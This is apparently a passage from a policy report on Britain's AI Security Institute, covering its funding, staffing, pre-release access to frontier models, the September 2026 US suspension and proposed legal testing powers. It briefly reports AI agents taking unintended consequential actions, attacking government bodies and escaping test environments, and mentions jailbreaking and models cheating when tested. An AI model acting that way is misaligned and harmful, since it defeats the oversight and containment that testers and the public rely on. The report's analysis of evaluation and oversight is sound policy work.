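AISI used an existing exemption to get round this. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what happened after AISI approached it in 2024. DSIT argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that the skills did not exist elsewhere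 in government. The Commission then tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for specified types of role, provided that it gave them technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported back regularly, and the Commission raised the department's allowance as it became more confident in the arrangement. The Commission publishes the exempted appointments at senior grades and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

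The exemptions bring people in quickly, but often for a fixed term. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment of 24 months. If an institute had 100 technical staff who each stayed for two years, it would have to replace 50 a year, or about one a week. A five-month project like Zero Energy would take about a fifth of a person's time there.

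AISI's real turnover is probably lower, because not everyone is on a temporary contract, but the government does not appear to publish a rate for the institute alone. Some senior people have left. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, gave evidence to MPs in October 2026 as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

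Pay is the obvious handicap in recruiting staff. In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised technical jobs with total packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. These combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which made up more than half the total at the top of the range. *Director AISI*, the advert for the institute's most senior post, lists £100,000 to £162,500. These are high salaries for a government department, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the private sector pays more. They nonetheless judge that AISI has been effective at bringing technical talent into government, so money cannot be the whole attraction. Few other employers can give researchers access to unreleased models from several competing companies.

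The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also loosened the usual nationality rules. In its job adverts, it encourages people who do not meet the standard requirements to apply, since it may be able to hire from any country. This considerably widens the pool of applicants, but work on classified material needs security clearance, so a new recruit may not be able to join every project.

### Computing power and secure premises

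Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The running cost of a test is roughly

cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, testing one model on a hypothetical set of 100 equally demanding tasks, with AISI's usual ten attempts per task, would cost $168,000. Trying five different scaffolds would cost $840,000, or about 1% of AISI's 2025/26 budget. Most tasks are shorter and cheaper than Zero Energy, but the cost rises with each extra model or scaffold and with more computing time.

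Closed models run on the developer's machines, so the institute needs only an online connection and a usage budget to test them. It needs its own or rented chips to run an open-weight model, retrain a model on a chosen task or study a model's internal activity. Britain has been building a network of public supercomputers for AI research. According to DSIT, one of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, launched in July 2025, and Britain has committed £1 billion to expand national capacity twentyfold. When the government founded AISI, it promised it priority access to this network, which university researchers also use.

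Secrecy is one reason to have a government institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A biologist can't judge a model's advice on a weapon without knowing what sound advice would be, and no government wants to give that knowledge to a private tester. According to a letter from Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, AISI works on such risks with the government's defence laboratory, the NCSC and the Home Office.

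A testing institute's premises have to contain the AI agents being tested as well as keep intruders out. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that OpenAI and Anthropic, like AISI, had reported incidents in which agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. An institute that tests hacking ability therefore needs engineers to build and monitor the containment as well as researchers to design the tests, and must pay for both from the same budget.

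### AISI beside its counterparts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. The figures published for these bodies are hard to compare because some are budgets, others are headcounts, and their dates differ.

| Body | Type | Published size | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Research body | £66m for 2025/26, then £60m a year | October 2025 |
| | | Over 100 technical staff | July 2026 |
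| | | £120m extra | October 2026 |
| US CAISI | Part of a standards agency | Up to $10m for the year, under its former name | March 2024 |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement office | About 140 staff planned | May 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research body | C$50m over five years | 2024 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Advisory and testing body | A$29.9m to set it up | Late 2025 |

The American figure is what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor, and the European one is what the Commission planned when it organised the office. Both figures are old, and both bodies may have grown since. AISI's 2025/26 budget was about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, nearly nine times the early American sum. CAISI can also draw on its parent agency's scientists, so the two institutes differ less in working capacity than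 in budget.

A larger budget also does not bring more influence over developers. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI, the best-funded institute in the table, which lost its early access for 17 days.

### Against the developers' budgets

Developers spend far more than testing institutes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. That is more than AISI's entire budget for 2025/26, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised a new government biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. At face value, the full amount is more than three years of AISI's £60 million baseline, but the credits cost the developers less than that because they set the price.

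The gap shows that developers can outbid the government for almost any researcher, that a public institute could not train its own frontier model to study, and that public science can easily come to depend on the companies it examines. But it is a poor guide to whether the testing is good enough. An auditor does not need as much revenue as the bank it audits, and twelve runs of the hardest British cyber test cost about $2,000. More useful measures would be how many important new models the institute tests before release, how long it takes to replace a test once models score near the maximum, and which risks it does not examine because it lacks staff.

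### Research body, standards body or enforcement office

Governments have placed their institutes in different parts of the state, which determines what officials can do when a test finds something dangerous. AISI is a research body, so it reports the finding to the developer and ministers. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for American industry. CAISI is therefore best suited to producing methods that companies agree to use. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps enforce the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider.

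An enforcement office needs lawyers and investigators as well as engineers, because a company may challenge its findings in court. A research body can publish a result with wide error bars and call it preliminary, but an office that wants to impose a fine based on the same result has to defend every step. The types overlap, though. For example, some of AISI's new money is for writing standards.

AISI's own position is not fully settled. In 2026, the UK government moved responsibility for it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, alongside a new AI taskforce (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). This brings AISI closer to the people who would act on its warnings. But the move was part of the break-up of DSIT, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create uncertainty and reduce focus,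 just as the department had recovered from its last reorganisation.

No act of Parliament protects AISI from another such move. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers earlier promised to establish the institute in law to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. They have not introduced a bill to do so.

### Trust against authority

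The argument for keeping the institute separate from any regulator is that developers tell a scientific partner things they would not tell an inspector. If the same staff could issue fines, company lawyers would want to vet every exchange. Narayan made a version of this argument in March 2026, when he said in an answer recorded by Hansard that close collaboration with industry enables information-sharing to mitigate risks. There is also a scientific reason for caution about creating a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a frontier regulator may eventually be needed, but notes that safety standards are still immature and that people disagree about whether to create one soon or wait.

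ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead turn AISI itself into an independent regulator with the authority to set and enforce safety standards. Such proposals are meant to fix a weakness that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described: voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, disclosure of an incident, or any action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. The lack of guaranteed action matters most. AISI and OpenAI agreed about the danger from GPT-6.2 Astra, so that case does not show what would have happened if they had disagreed.

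The events of September 2026 weaken the trust argument. AISI had no enforcement powers and had good relations with the companies, but it still lost access at another government's request. Merging the two functions would not have prevented this, though, and might well have made the companies more guarded in ordinary times.

British aviation separates the two jobs without leaving the experts powerless. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Investigators do not assign blame, which encourages pilots and engineers to talk, but their safety recommendations go to a regulator that can act on them. A similar arrangement could suit the flexible, principles-based regulator that Ritchie and colleagues propose for the most advanced AI development. The regulator would hold the legal powers and ask AISI for technical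 advice, under published rules about which findings AISI must pass on and which stay between AISI and the developer.

On balance, separating the testing institute from the regulator seems the better design, but only if there is a regulator. Britain currently has AISI to gather knowledge but no AI regulator. If Britain creates one that cannot borrow AISI's staff, the two bodies will compete with each other, and with developers, for the same few hundred people.

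### Skills in the sector regulators

Regulators that already have legal powers are short of the expertise that AISI has collected. In 2024 the Commons science committee worried that they were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command", Computer Weekly reported. The government had given regulators £10 million to build their AI skills. If the 14 bodies it had asked for plans had split the money equally, each would have received the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

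A regulator's needs are easier to judge from what the money would buy than from the comparison with Microsoft. Each share comes to about £714,000, which would pay just under five people for a year at AISI's top technical salary, before pensions, equipment or computing. That might be enough to write guidance but would not sustain a testing team.

Regulators' workload is also growing. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee questioned regulators' capacity and pointed to Ofcom, which had just gained broad new powers under the Online Safety Act. DSIT's accounts show that it spent £34 million on Ofcom and £11 million on the Information Commissioner's Office in 2025–26. The total is less than AISI's budget for the year, although both regulators also collect fees from the organisations they oversee.

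Central government has a limited supply of skilled staff to draw on either. Digital and data staff made up 5.2% of the civil service in March 2025, up from 3.6% four years earlier, and most of their jobs have nothing to do with frontier AI. Ministers want the share to reach 10% by 2030, which would require it to grow more than twice as fast as it did over those four years.

AISI could fill part of this gap. It knows how general-purpose models fail, how easily users get round their safeguards and how to contain an agent during a test, and every regulator will need some of that knowledge. But it lacks expertise in the sectors they regulate, and they cannot answer sector-specific questions from a model's score on a cyber range. The medicines regulator needs clinical evidence to judge whether diagnostic software is safe for patients. The Financial Conduct Authority needs to understand how a bank's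 lending model treats its customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office needs to establish whether a company had a lawful reason to use personal data. Ofcom may need to know how a platform's moderation software behaves across millions of posts.

There are also too few specialists. If AISI divided 100 technical staff equally among 14 regulators, each would get about seven and nobody would be left to test new models. Shared tools, short secondments and a common record of known model weaknesses would make better use of them. Four regulators (Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority) have pooled some of their work since 2020 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The medicines regulator was not a founding member. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) still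 found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, which leaves some people harmed by AI without redress. Lending specialists to each regulator would not solve that, because somebody also has to decide which regulator is responsible.

### Widening AISI's role

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer count on privileged access to new models and should take on additional work, chiefly supporting private AI assurance. Assurance firms check, for a fee, whether a system is as safe or reliable as its supplier claims. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the British industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That would be nearly twentyfold growth within a few years, so the estimate is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

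Under their plan, AISI would maintain Inspect as shared software, which would save new firms the cost of building their own. AISI would also help define what a firm must be able to do before it can assess AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, where the government may insist on a domestic tester. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks the competence of testers and certifiers, could then certify firms against those requirements, giving public bodies a list of suppliers to hire. They also want AISI and ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, to develop research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

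They also warn that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they call "its most critical asset". They say it should not become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. AISI already funds research to some extent, with more than £15 million in grants for outside work. The Commons committee is also worried about talent, and wants the government to protect and strengthen AISI's access to it.

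The assurance plan would also give AISI a conflict of interest. An institute that helps firms to win business, writes the requirements they must meet and supplies the software they use would find it awkward to announce that their work was poor. Leaving certification to the accreditation service reduces that problem and saves AISI time. But AISI would still need people who understand how tests fail to write the requirements, and those people would otherwise be building the successor to Zero Energy.

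## How governments get access to models before release

Britain's AISI can test an unreleased closed model only if the developer agrees, and that agreement rests on summit statements and memoranda that are not legally enforceable. The United States also began with voluntary agreements, but in 2026 officials used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### From Bletchley to the present agreements

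In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. He sought a wider promise that November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading developers that states should help to test new models before and after release. These developers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

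The Bletchley statement on testing did not specify how early a government would get access to a model, which version it would get, or for how long. A developer that offered two days of access to the public version could have claimed that it had met its commitment.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments on government access were weaker than those made at Bletchley. The signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how governments were involved, if at all, so a company could honour the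 commitments without giving any government access to a model.

Most access comes from agreements between one government and one developer. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI reached similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The British government has also signed memoranda, including one with OpenAI in July 2025 that is not legally binding but promises more sharing of technical information with AISI.

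### What a developer can provide

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself. Each kind permits different tests.

| What the institute receives | What it can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public version, through the ordinary interface | What a customer can do, including by jailbreaking | What the model could do without safeguards |
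| A checkpoint before release | The same, while the developer can still fix faults | Whether the final version will behave the same way |
| A version with safeguards off | The model's full ability in hacking or biology | How well the public safeguards work |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating or of awareness that it is a test | Anything the model does not write down |
| Permission to fine-tune | Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | What happens inside the model |
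| The weights, or readings of internal activity | Whether internal signals reveal deception | How to interpret many of those signals |
| Company documents | Training methods, security and the developer's own tests | Whether the documents are complete |

An institute usually needs several of these kinds of access. Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what someone who stole it could do. The risk from an ordinary customer also depends on the safeguards, so the institute needs the protected version too. Access to the model's written reasoning often requires separate permission, because some developers show customers only a summary of it. Documents matter most for questions about the company itself, such as how it trains and protects its models.

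Closed developers are the most reluctant to share weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A second copy in a government building would give thieves another target. It would be safer to leave the weights on the developer's machines and let testers fine-tune the model or read its internal activity remotely, though the developer would have to build and maintain that connection.

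The length of access also matters, as does the number of copies of the model that the institute may run at once. Suppose AISI wanted ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt took 15 hours, about the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The 15,000 hours of running time would require about 156 copies running in parallel to finish in four days, or about 21 to finish in 30 days. A developer could grant a month's access and still prevent a thorough test by setting a low usage limit.

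### Which developers gave access

In April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that AISI still couldn't test most leading models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had offered anything close to early access. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it that June. Later in 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers received the findings before release, and the institutes published them about four weeks after the Claude launch and two weeks after o1's.

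Google reportedly gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after opening the model to the public in March 2025. Google labelled that version experimental and published a safety document about three weeks after the public opening. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google maintained it was honouring. The dispute was partly about whether an experimental version counts as a release. For safety purposes it should, because the public can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

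xAI also signed at Seoul but missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework, which it published that August. In July it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Neither lapse concerned government access directly. But a company that is late with a document it writes itself gives little reason for confidence that it will make time for outside testers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented records of cooperation with AISI, although Anthropic's was interrupted in September 2026. All of this evidence comes from disclosures by companies, institutes and journalists. No government keeps a public register of which model versions its institute received and when, so a missing announcement does not prove that a developer refused access.

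Governments are least likely to get early access to open-weight models, for which early testing is most valuable. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after a bad result, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Once the weights are published, an institute can download them without permission, remove the model's safeguards, fine-tune it and study its internal activity. AISI can therefore examine a model like Kimi K3 more deeply than most closed models, though usually too late to influence its release.

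Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit them to the British or American government. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, did not. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), acknowledged the difficulty that October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying that "increasingly capable models are distributed openly" and that this made it impossible for any country to be an isolated island.

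### The interruption of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, to approved partners only. The model had relaxed safeguards, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not receive it. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and other companies.

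OpenAI behaved differently that week, letting AISI test GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. The problem then looked like one company's decision about one model. Even so, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared reviews of frontier AI would be left to Washington alone.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Burnham had met Donald Trump at the United Nations. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the request as the institute's second blow that month.

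*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the White House made the request because the companies were American and because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

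The security argument has some merit. A model that can break into a hardened network is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation with early access is another possible source of a leak. Defenders also benefit from a head start. But AISI wanted the models only for testing, and its findings help developers fix faults before launch. The two countries' institutes had already tested models together in 2024, so there was no technical reason for the British review to wait until the American one had finished. If a company releases a model as soon as the US review ends, an ally that has to wait for that review gets no early access.

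The claim that this was already standing policy is harder to assess. Such a policy would explain why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, but AISI tested GPT-6 Astra that same week. American officials may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been looser than the official suggested. It is also unclear from the public record how far Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 by choice and how far it was following the government's wishes.

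The White House had dropped its request by 11 October, when The Telegraph reported the change. Narayan had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, and it covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Butcher. Reuters described the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

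Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the press reports of 24 September and 11 October. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most sensitive model, since at least 1 September, which would make the interruption for that model 40 days. The end date is also approximate, because nobody has published the day each model arrived.

Neither government appears to have published the terms on which access resumed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) stated on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not explain whether American agencies still go first, which versions AISI receives, or what would stop the White House from making the same request again. OpenAI's cooperation recovered quickly, and by 10 November AISI was testing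 GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

### From voluntary testing to export controls in the United States

American access was also formally voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order stated that the framework would not become a licensing regime. Thirty days would allow much more testing than the four days AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra, but "up to" doesn't guarantee a minimum.

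On 12 June, before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, the rules that limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Jones reports that the department was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. A company that serves customers online may be unable to check their nationalities reliably, so a ban on foreign users can have the same effect as banning the product. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

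Next, in late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told CNN that the company and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

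At a briefing that week, OpenAI executives said that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* called this a "very weird interim period" in which working with the government on a launch did not seem very voluntary. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products even though it had refused nothing that the public knew of, so OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as casual.

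The government then also began to influence which customers got access. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected organisations access to powerful cyber models. Both programmes came to need government approval for their partner lists through a scheme named Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House described participation as voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC otherwise.

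In October 2026 Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system. It argued that licensing combines a review before release, an official who can withhold approval, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. The June order provided for the review, White House offices filled the official's role, and the Anthropic episode showed what the penalty might be. However, the order expressly disclaimed licensing, no act of Congress required developers to obtain permission, and OpenAI was formally free to refuse.

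The argument is persuasive for the leading closed developers, because a company that expects the government to pull its product if it ignores a request will behave much as if it needed a licence. But this system lacks the usual protections of a licensing law, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in autumn 2026 the administration refused to hand over key documents about its framework, despite an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. Without seeing the standard, developers cannot easily prepare for it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

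The system also has a large gap because it would exclude open-weight models, including those from Meta, Nvidia and Chinese developers. In August, White House officials told companies that they would review only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on AISI's cyber tests, so holding back a dangerous closed model would not gain defenders much time.

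On 29 September, while AISI's access was suspended, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that Butcher describes as self-regulation. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

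Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord does cover Meta and Nvidia, whose open-weight models fall outside the pre-release review. But an audit by someone the company chooses and pays differs from a government test, and is better suited to checking whether the company follows its own procedures than to discovering what a new model can do. The administration's AI task force went somewhat further on 9 October, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

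### The value and the weakness of voluntary access

Speed is the best argument for voluntary access. AISI was testing an Anthropic model before release within about seven months of the Bletchley summit, whereas the Online Safety Act took 71 months from white paper to first duties. Voluntary terms can also improve without a change in the law. A developer can agree to turn off a model's safeguards for a test or share its reasoning as soon as the institute shows why it needs either, while a statute written in 2023 to list the required forms of access might have omitted both.

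Developers also gain from cooperating. They get free testing by people with access to classified knowledge, and they can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their product. These incentives have been strong enough to get governments access to some of the most capable models.

But they are weakest when testing matters most. A developer has more reason to cooperate on a model it expects to pass than on one that might embarrass it or delay a competitive launch. Governments are also most protective of the most dangerous models. Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI did not get, had relaxed safeguards and specialised in two of AISI's main areas of concern. If an institute doesn't get to test sensitive models, its results will make models as a whole look safer than they are.

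Voluntary access also gives an institute little bargaining power. In October, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but AISI could not have enforced that advice. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing because Britain might lose the newest models, which shows how dependence on goodwill can discourage a government from seeking firmer arrangements. The September episode shows that avoiding legislation had not made access secure, though he may still be right, since a British law might provoke a longer break.

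A statutory power would work better against a reluctant developer than against a reluctant US government. If Britain and the United States gave contradictory instructions, an American company would probably obey the United States, which has already taken two models off the market. Britain therefore also needs an understanding with the United States, and a written one would be more useful than the unpublished arrangement of October. It could let AISI and CAISI test in parallel, as they did in 2024, and set the minimum number of days for testing, the versions each institute receives and the notice either government must give before suspending access. This would not require an act of Parliament, but either side could still withdraw.

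## Legal powers to require tests and stop a release

Before it came to power, the Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to go further than voluntary access, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, Britain has no such rules, and ministers have given different answers about whether it should have them.

### A promise without a bill

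Ministers weakened the promise within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, they said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). They sounded firmer in their reply to the Commons science committee. According to SCL, they agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models.

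In June 2025, however, The Guardian reported that ministers had put off a short bill on AI safety in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. That made quick passage less likely, because copyright was among the most bitterly contested subjects in Parliament that year. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention any AI bill. Two weeks earlier, according to Hansard, Narayan had told MPs that, for most AI systems, regulation should apply where people use them.

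Burnham's government has made conflicting statements about whether it will legislate. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. At Labour's autumn conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October he promised in a Cabinet Office statement to "legislate wherever necessary". On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law altogether.

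Nearly 29 months passed between the first King's Speech and that interview. For the Online Safety Act, the same stage of deciding what to do took 20 months. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles at least every eight months, so it grew at least twelvefold while ministers were deciding.

### Ten gaps in British law

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the fullest official account of what a statute would have to add. It listed ten gaps:

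- no definition of the harms and the level of risk that society will accept
- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent check on developers' safety claims
- too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
- no duty to produce safety evidence before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
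- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The missing definition of "too dangerous" is the most awkward gap, because most of the other powers depend on it. An official cannot stop a model for being too dangerous until somebody has defined the term. The committee gives that decision to the government, accountable to Parliament. At present each developer makes it in its own safety framework. OpenAI, for example, wrote the "Critical" threshold that GPT-6.2 Astra reached and decided what should happen next.

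The committee's reasoning implies that AISI should not hold these powers, because the committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI's work has relied on. The Tony Blair Institute says outright that AISI should not become a regulator. A minister or a separate body would then have to issue the orders.

The committee thinks no single law would be enough and suggests combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty is the most interesting of these for a government worried about pace, because it does not go out of date when a new hazard appears. British workplace safety law has relied on a general duty since 1974, when Parliament told employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable" and left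 the details of particular machines to regulations and guidance. But a developer cannot tell from the statute how much testing is enough, so a regulator has to explain it and the courts have to settle disputes.

### What each power would involve

A statute has to specify what triggers each power and who decides. It also has to give officials some way to enforce these powers against companies whose staff and computers are mostly abroad. The table lists the most likely choices.

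| Power | Possible trigger | Who would decide | Hold over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | A planned release, or training above a set amount of computation | A regulator, advised by AISI | A condition of selling in Britain |
| Incident reports | An incident or a near miss | The developer first, then the regulator | Fines, and reports from British customers |
| Independent audit | A date each year, or a major release | An approved auditor | A condition of selling in Britain |
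| Controls on internal use | A model passing a danger threshold inside the company | The developer, under rules that a regulator checks | Weak, unless the work happens in Britain |
| Halt to release | A refused test, or a risk above the legal limit | A regulator or minister, subject to appeal | Stops supply in Britain only |

The simplest trigger for government access is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A developer can forecast this amount before training starts, so the duty can begin early. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained specifically for hacking may be more dangerous than a large general one. The statute would also have to specify how many days of testing the government gets and on which versions of the model, because a bare right of "access" would be as vague as the Bletchley statement.

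Incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), AI agents from American companies have attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Any sensible definition would cover those attacks. It is harder to draft a definition that covers an agent that escapes its test environment and does no damage. The developer may be the only one who knows about such an escape, and it may be the best warning of something worse. Civil aviation deals with this problem by requiring reports of near misses as well as crashes.

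An auditor would use documents and interviews to check, for example, whether the company ran the tests described in its safety framework and restricted access to the model weights. The statute would have to make the auditor independent enough to displease the client.

A law on releases would miss internal use. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before anyone outside can buy it, and AISI's letter to Burnham was about that practice. Britain could inspect Google DeepMind's work in London, but for research that OpenAI or Anthropic does in San Francisco, it could only demand evidence when the company later wants to sell the model in Britain.

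The British government can stop the sale of a British AI company, but it has no similar power to stop the release of an AI model. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British and foreign buyers of companies in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, may have to notify the government first. Ministers then have 30 working days to clear the deal or examine it further. If a deal needs approval and goes ahead without it, the deal is void.

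The comparison also raises the question of what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, which proposals for AI often leave vague. If the model is approved automatically, a short-staffed regulator will let dangerous models through. If it is refused automatically, the regulator has become a licensing authority, and a backlog will keep harmless models off the market. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Thirty working days would be about six weeks, a long time in a market where competitors launch models within days of each other. A workable compromise might let the launch proceed by default but allow the regulator to order a short, renewable halt if the developer has refused a test or AISI has found a specific danger. For open-weight models, the halt would have to come before publication.

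Liability would work more slowly than any of these, because claims come after harm has occurred. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. A hospital that buys a model cannot retrain it, so on that principle the developer should answer for faults in the model and the hospital for using it carelessly.

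### Orders to companies abroad

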